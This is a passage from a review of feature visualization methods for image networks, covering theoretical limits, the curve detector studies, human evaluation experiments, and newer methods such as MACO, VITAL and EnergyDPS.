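Knowing more about the function helps only if it narrows down the possible functions a great deal. Geirhos and colleagues considered three tasks: predicting f(x) exactly, predicting it to within a chosen error, and telling whether it is closer to the function's maximum or minimum. The results are the same for the first two tasks.

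| What the viewer knows about the function | Can predict its value? | Can tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
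| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means success is not guaranteed, so a viewer may still predict some units correctly. Participants in earlier experiments, for instance, did better than chance with visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a person's assumptions can happen to suit a particular unit, but the person cannot know in advance when they do.

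Researchers do not yet know how often trained networks contain misleading units. The counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, such as one that stays flat, rises and becomes flat again. But Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that estimating how often this happens would require a much better theory of which functions training produces.

The theorems give no reason to trust photographs more than synthetic images. Their argument also applies to dataset examples and to sets of varied visualizations, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby. More generally, no finite list of images determines an unrestricted function. An interpretation based on a few images of any kind therefore needs testing on others.

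Limiting the search can remove some of the ambiguity. If the optimizer for the two-pixel image starts at (0.5, 0.5) and can move at most 0.5 from there, the highest activation it can reach is at (1, 0.5) for f and at (0.5, 0) for g. The visualizations therefore differ, and each shows which pixel matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that such regularization could make linear functions predictable. Whole networks are not linear, but the example shows that a constraint can make an image more informative as well as more attractive.

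If simpler functions are easier to understand from their maxima, people should find units that behave more linearly easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 whose interpretability had been measured in an earlier experiment. For each unit, they ran feature visualization starting from the 20 dataset examples that activated it most strongly, and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps, which would be zero for a linear function. Units whose gradients changed direction less at the start of optimization tended to be more interpretable, with a Spearman correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001).

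This evidence is preliminary. The correlation weakened with all 512 steps included, and a second measure of linearity, the distance of the optimization path from a straight line, was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (r = 0.02, p = 0.86).

### Curve detectors

The best evidence for feature visualization comes from a case in which researchers checked the images against several other kinds of data. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in mixed3b, a fairly early layer of Inception-V1. Every visualization of these units showed a curve, even when the objective rewarded variety. The researchers proposed that each unit detects curves of a particular orientation and spent months testing the idea.

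One test used photographs that activated unit 379 to different degrees. Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. He grouped them by whether they contained a curve like the one in the visualization, an imperfect version of it, a curve facing another way or no curve. The groups corresponded closely to different levels of activation. This tests the visualization quite directly, because the labels depended on similarity to it, but Cammarata did all the labelling and knew the hypothesis.

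The agreement was clearest for strong activations, which are rare. The unit is active in only about 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and many weak activations came from images labelled as having no curve. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by its size, as a rough measure of how much it affects the rest of the network. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total. A closer analysis showed that some of the remainder came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed when labelling.

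Other tests did not depend on anyone's labels. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs, each unit responded most strongly around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response faded, another's grew. They also drew curves of varying orientation and curvature. The drawings that most strongly activated a unit resembled its visualization, and some produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Among shapes partway between an angle and a curve, rounder ones activated the units more.

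These results are hard to explain if the visualizations were only artefacts of optimization. A drawn curve contains none of the texture that the optimizer adds, yet it activates the unit very strongly. The drawings also showed, as the visualizations had not, that tiny changes in a curve's orientation or curvature could change the activation dramatically. The visualizations contain small lines perpendicular to the curve, for which Cammarata and colleagues list several possible explanations without settling on one.

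Curves are also unusually easy to study. A researcher can draw thousands of them with exact orientations, which is impossible for dog fur or car doors, and the units that detect them are only a few layers from the image. Many other units, even in early layers, are harder to interpret. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to these layers. These are networks that represent a layer's activations as combinations of a larger set of features. At least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to help represent interpretable features. Visualizing one such neuron may produce a confusing image even if the optimization works, because the interpretable feature is spread over several neurons.

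Cammarata and colleagues themselves warned against relying on visualizations alone. A unit might respond to something different when it is weakly active, and an image made to maximize its activation would not show this. They wrote that there is "no substitute to simply looking" at a unit's responses to images from the dataset to find out how it behaves in practice.

### Exploration and confirmation

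In their conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature visualization to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them. The curve study fits this advice. The visualizations suggested what the units detect, and the photographs and drawings provided most of the evidence that they do detect it.

Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining visualizations with dataset examples and other methods, but they warn that someone who controls a network can manipulate its dataset examples too. They advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on visualizations of networks they did not train. They recommend that researchers who develop new visualization methods run the sanity check. In the longer term, they suggest either abandoning activation maximization or building networks with a simpler structure, in which a maximum reveals more about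 the rest of the function.

Some later work addresses the same gap between synthetic images and photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), for example, guides the optimization with statistics from real images. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) addresses a related problem in feature attribution, which marks the image regions that influenced a decision. The problem, which the paper calls pathway rerouting, is that the network can reach the same output by a different internal path.

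*Probing the Probes* (2025) uses visualizations for exploration, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend. It examines concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations meant to represent concepts such as "car" or "horse". The optimized images for six concepts were sometimes hard to interpret, but they exaggerated features of the concept and were consistent with the photographs that best matched each direction.

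## Do the pictures help people, and do newer methods do better?

A feature visualization can lead to good hypotheses only if people draw roughly the right conclusions from it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first experiment on this for units inside a network. Each trial concerned one channel of Inception-V1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the channel on one side of the screen and nine that activated it very little on the other. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, and participants chose the one they thought activated the channel more. To make the task as easy as possible, the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations.

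Some trials used synthetic images made with the 2017 method, and others used dataset examples. Ten participants chose correctly 82 ± 4 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 ± 2 percent with dataset examples. Without any reference images, they did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. They were also more confident with dataset examples and answered 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was wider, with 72 percent accuracy for synthetic images and 91 percent for dataset examples. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the way many publications present a unit, accuracy fell to 64 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for dataset examples.

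Photographs have an advantage in this task because the images to be judged are also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair because researchers want to explain how units respond to natural images. But the task cannot show why a participant was right. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes and its top photographs all show dogs on grass. A participant who concludes that the unit detects grass will still choose correctly if the new photograph shows a dog on grass. Olah and colleagues claimed that optimized images have one main advantage, which is that they separate the cause of a response from what accompanies it, but this would not raise anyone's score in this example.

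### Covering part of an image

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) tested that advantage in an experiment. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel square covered. They placed the square to make the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that the channel responds to eyes should do better than someone who knows only that it responds to photographs of dogs.

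Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. The two first authors also answered every trial to estimate the best performance one could expect.

| Reference images | Crowd workers (% correct) | Two authors (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 |
| Dataset examples | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 |
| Both kinds | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 |
| Dataset examples, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |
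| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |

The paper's abstract reports 68 percent accuracy for the crowd workers who saw synthetic images. Either way, the images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Workers without reference images beat chance because covering an object usually matters more than covering sky. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63 percent accuracy.

The experiment is better at ruling out a large advantage for synthetic images than a small one. Even the people who designed the task never scored above 73 percent, so a more informative image would have had little room to raise scores. A fixed-size square may also cover an eye together with half the face, and then knowing exactly what the unit detects doesn't help.

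### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the first task with nine networks and 767 units. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. With dataset examples, workers were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. They were less accurate with synthetic images for all seven networks for which the researchers made them.

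No network was easier to interpret than Inception-V1. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and the vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and combines information across them, were both harder to interpret. More training data did not help. Training against adversarial examples did help when people were shown synthetic images. Their answers were significantly better with images from a ResNet-50 trained this way than with those from any other network except Inception-V1.

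The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by taking the photographs to be judged from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance, and accuracy with dataset examples also dropped sharply. The 82 percent accuracy in the first experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well people understand a unit's more ordinary responses.

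The comparison between networks is less reliable for synthetic images than for photographs. Researchers had tuned feature visualization mainly on Inception-V1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images for other networks but kept the rest of the method. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to do so. For the other networks, low scores could mean that the units are hard to interpret or that the optimizer made poor images of them.

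### MACO

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found evidence that the optimizer does make poor images for some newer networks. They used the Fourier parameterization to make ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 classes, then measured the average strength of each wave. Although this parameterization slows the growth of fine waves, they were still much stronger in the transformer's images than in photographs. This was not the case with older networks such as VGG.

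Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave. A wave has a strength r and a phase φ, which determines its position: changing the phase slides the wave along without making it stronger. MACO sets each strength to its average in natural images and optimizes only the phases:

φ* = argmax_φ E_t[a(t(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))], with r = E_x[|F(x)|]

Here F is the Fourier transform, a is the unit's activation, E_t averages over random transformations t, and E_x averages over photographs x. Changing only the phases can still change the image a great deal, because an edge appears wherever many waves line up, and people recognize objects more by phase than by strength. MACO optimizes half as many numbers as the Fourier parameterization and needs only two transformations, random crops and added noise.

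Fixing the strengths of the frequencies also fixes the image's overall contrast. If a unit responds to one small object, the optimizer can leave the rest of the image plain only by concentrating the contrast in that object, so some filler is likely. Fel and colleagues therefore add a transparency map. This takes little extra computation, because backpropagation already computes the gradient for the pixels on its way to the phases. The program saves this gradient at every step and averages the results. Areas with large averages become opaque and the others fade. The 2018 method made opacity part of the optimization, whereas this map is added afterwards. The procedure does not test whether the opaque area would activate the unit by itself.

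To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues gave 500 class visualizations from each of three networks to six other classifiers. Averaged over the six, these are the percentages of images that the classifiers assigned to the intended class:

| Network visualized | Fourier parameterization | MACO |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT (vision transformer) | 40 | 81 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 40 | 64 |
| ResNetV2 (convolutional) | 38 | 91 |

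These scores show that MACO's images contain features that many classifiers use, but an image would not score higher for showing a quirk of the network under study. The scores also seem to depend heavily on settings. When Görgün and colleagues ran MACO on a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels, the same network recognized only 29 percent of the images, compared with 21 percent for the Fourier parameterization.

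Fel and colleagues also repeated the covering experiment, with 174 participants and three networks, but changed where the second square went. In a pilot with the original placement, the second square often covered only background, and people who saw no visualizations were right 83 percent of the time. In the main study, it covered a different object or another part of the same object.

Seeing MACO's images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with seeing no images, or by 2 with the transparency map. The Fourier images multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Someone who would be right half the time without images would be right about 72, 67 and 56 percent of the time, respectively. MACO's advantage over the Fourier images was significant. The difference between its two versions was not significant, so there is no evidence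 that the transparency map helped.

This is good evidence that MACO makes more useful class images for these networks. It does not show that MACO explains hidden units, since the study tested only class units. A participant who recognizes a crocodile in the visualization can look for one in the photograph, so the word "crocodile" might have worked as well. The study also didn't compare MACO with dataset examples, which had been the harder standard to beat.

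### VITAL

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, does not maximize a unit's activation at all. To visualize a class, the program runs 50 photographs of it through the network. For each channel in several layers, it sorts the activations at all positions from largest to smallest and averages the sorted lists over the photographs. It then changes a random image until the image's own sorted activations match. The loss for one channel is

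(1/n) Σ_k (z_k − r_k)²

where n is the number of positions, z_k is the image's kth largest activation and r_k is the average kth largest for the photographs.

Suppose a channel has four positions and the photographs average (5, 1, 0, 0). An image with activations (0, 1, 5, 0) has a loss of zero, because sorting ignores position. An image that repeats the pattern everywhere, with activations (5, 5, 5, 5), has a loss of 16.5. VITAL thus discourages the repetition typical of older visualizations. But the loss contains little information about layout, and Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL struggles with complex arrangements such as an ambulance.

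For a hidden unit, the photographs are small patches that strongly activate it. The program also multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the unit's response. Without this weighting, the image for a unit that responds to an animal's ear might be full of grass because the animals in the patches stood on grass.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognize. CLIP, the network that matches images with text, identified the class in 67 percent of VITAL's images of ResNet-50 classes, compared with 13 percent for MACO, 7 percent for the Fourier parameterization and 69 percent for real photographs. Another test, on 90 hidden units, measured activation rather than appearance. VITAL's images activated the units about as strongly as the 50 best photographs did, while images from the other two methods usually activated them less. This is strange,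 because those methods are designed to maximize activation, and it may mean that their settings were poor.

Görgün and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, 58 participants rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images of hidden units matched the patches that most activated those units, and described class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The patch-matching task favours VITAL, because VITAL optimizes its images to resemble such patches inside the network. The free descriptions are more convincing, since participants were not told the class name. The median similarity between the descriptions and the true class name, as computed by a language model, was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

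The second study used the covering task with 42 participants.

| Method | Class units (% correct) | Hidden units (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100 | 95 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | not applicable |
| MACO | 93 | 89 |
| Fourier parameterization | 90 | 87 |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of real images and works only for classes. The differences between methods are small. The percentages for class units are consistent with 42 answers per method, and if so, VITAL led the Fourier parameterization by four answers. The study had no group without images, which matters because such a group scored 83 percent in Fel and colleagues' pilot. The study also did not include dataset examples, although VITAL needs photographs to make its images and a researcher could look at those instead.

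### EnergyDPS

In May 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed replacing the search for a best image with a probability distribution over images. Let p(x) be the probability of a natural image x. Their distribution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x))

where β controls how strongly the unit's activation a(x) counts. Suppose that 90 percent of images have activation 1 and 10 percent have activation 3. With β = 1, the second group's share rises to 45 percent, and with β = 2 to 86 percent. Of all distributions with the same average activation, q is the closest to p as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

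Zhou and colleagues use this framework to criticize both older approaches. An image that maximizes a unit's activation can be very unlike the images that typically activate it. Dataset examples are natural images, but a search with an activation cut-off counts an image just above it as evidence and excludes one just below. When activations that high are rare, many of the selected images are barely above the cut-off, so moving it slightly can change which images are selected.

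Nobody knows p exactly, so their method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model in its place. Generation starts from noise. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the finished image. The program then computes the gradient of the unit's activation for that estimate and nudges the noisy image in that direction. The method needs no text prompt, which Zhou and colleagues consider important because many features are not easy to describe in words.

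Researchers tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a recent vision model, using features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models rated sets of images for 100 features, without knowing which method had made them. The raters scored how clearly the images shared a concept on a scale from 1 to 4. The people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, MACO 1.92, and DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through prompts, 1.95. The AI models also preferred EnergyDPS. But images can clearly share a concept that isn't the one the feature represents, and the raters did not have to predict anything about the network.

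### Realism and faithfulness

The newer methods make their images realistic by adding information that doesn't come from the unit, and it matters what that information is. MACO uses the same set of wave strengths for every unit, so if its images show a crocodile for one class and broccoli for another, the difference must come from the network or the random start. EnergyDPS also uses the same diffusion model for every unit, but that model has learned what crocodiles look like and can complete one from a hint of scales. VITAL uses different photographs for each unit, so two of its images may differ because the photographs did.

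The problem is greater for classes, because VITAL's standard objective compares activations in earlier layers and does not include the class unit. The class name determines which photographs the program uses, but changing the weights that connect the unit to the rest of the network would not change the objective. An image for "tiger" therefore shows what those earlier layers preserve from photographs of tigers, which is not quite the same as what makes the network classify an image as a tiger.

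When Görgün and colleagues added relevance to the objective for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spore print, with little emphasis on the stem. They describe the choice as a trade-off between an image that people understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. In another experiment, they added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set. CLIP's accuracy on the resulting images fell from 67 to 47 percent, while ResNet-50 still classified 99.9 percent of them correctly. Because ResNet-50's answer stayed the same as the content of the images changed, researchers cannot use that answer to determine which content came from the class unit.

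EnergyDPS has a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues generated images that activated one feature about equally, between 16 and 18, while steering them more and more strongly towards a text prompt. The subject of the images changed greatly. They present this as a warning against text guidance, but it also shows that very different realistic images can activate a feature about equally. Without a prompt, the diffusion model largely determines which of these images is produced. The researchers acknowledge that the model may be biased towards natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that are important to how the network works.

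MACO also has this trade-off. When Fel and colleagues removed its crops and noise on FlexiViT, the average class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs of the class. They point out that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature, and that such an image would score worse on their own measures.

### Use in 2025

Recent work often applies feature visualization to directions in a layer's activations instead of single units. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on ResNet-18 and used activation maximization to visualize one of the autoencoder's features. Starting from noise, the image developed round shapes and then the dimpled texture of a golf ball. *SALVE* also marked which regions of photographs activated the features, and examined the photographs that most activated a "tower" feature.

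The best evidence about the features came from changing the network's weights. When Flovik suppressed a "church" feature this way, accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, with little effect on other classes. Suppressing the "tower" feature mainly reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped. An optimized image of a tower could not have shown which class relied on the feature.

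*Probing the Probes* uses visualizations to examine what a concept vector responds to, which accuracy scores cannot show. A concept vector usually comes from a classifier trained to separate activations for images with and without a concept. The researchers collected images that such a classifier had wrongly identified as containing the concept, and trained a second classifier to detect those images instead. Across 148 concepts, these second classifiers detected the original concept with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary classifiers, even though their training images did not contain it. A vector labelled "horse" may therefore respond largely to the surroundings in which horses appear.

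A researcher who expected a horse can catch such an error if the optimized image shows a fence or a field. An ugly image made with few outside assumptions about how images should look may be more useful here than a realistic one. A method that used photographs of horses as its reference could produce a convincing horse even if the vector mostly represented the field.
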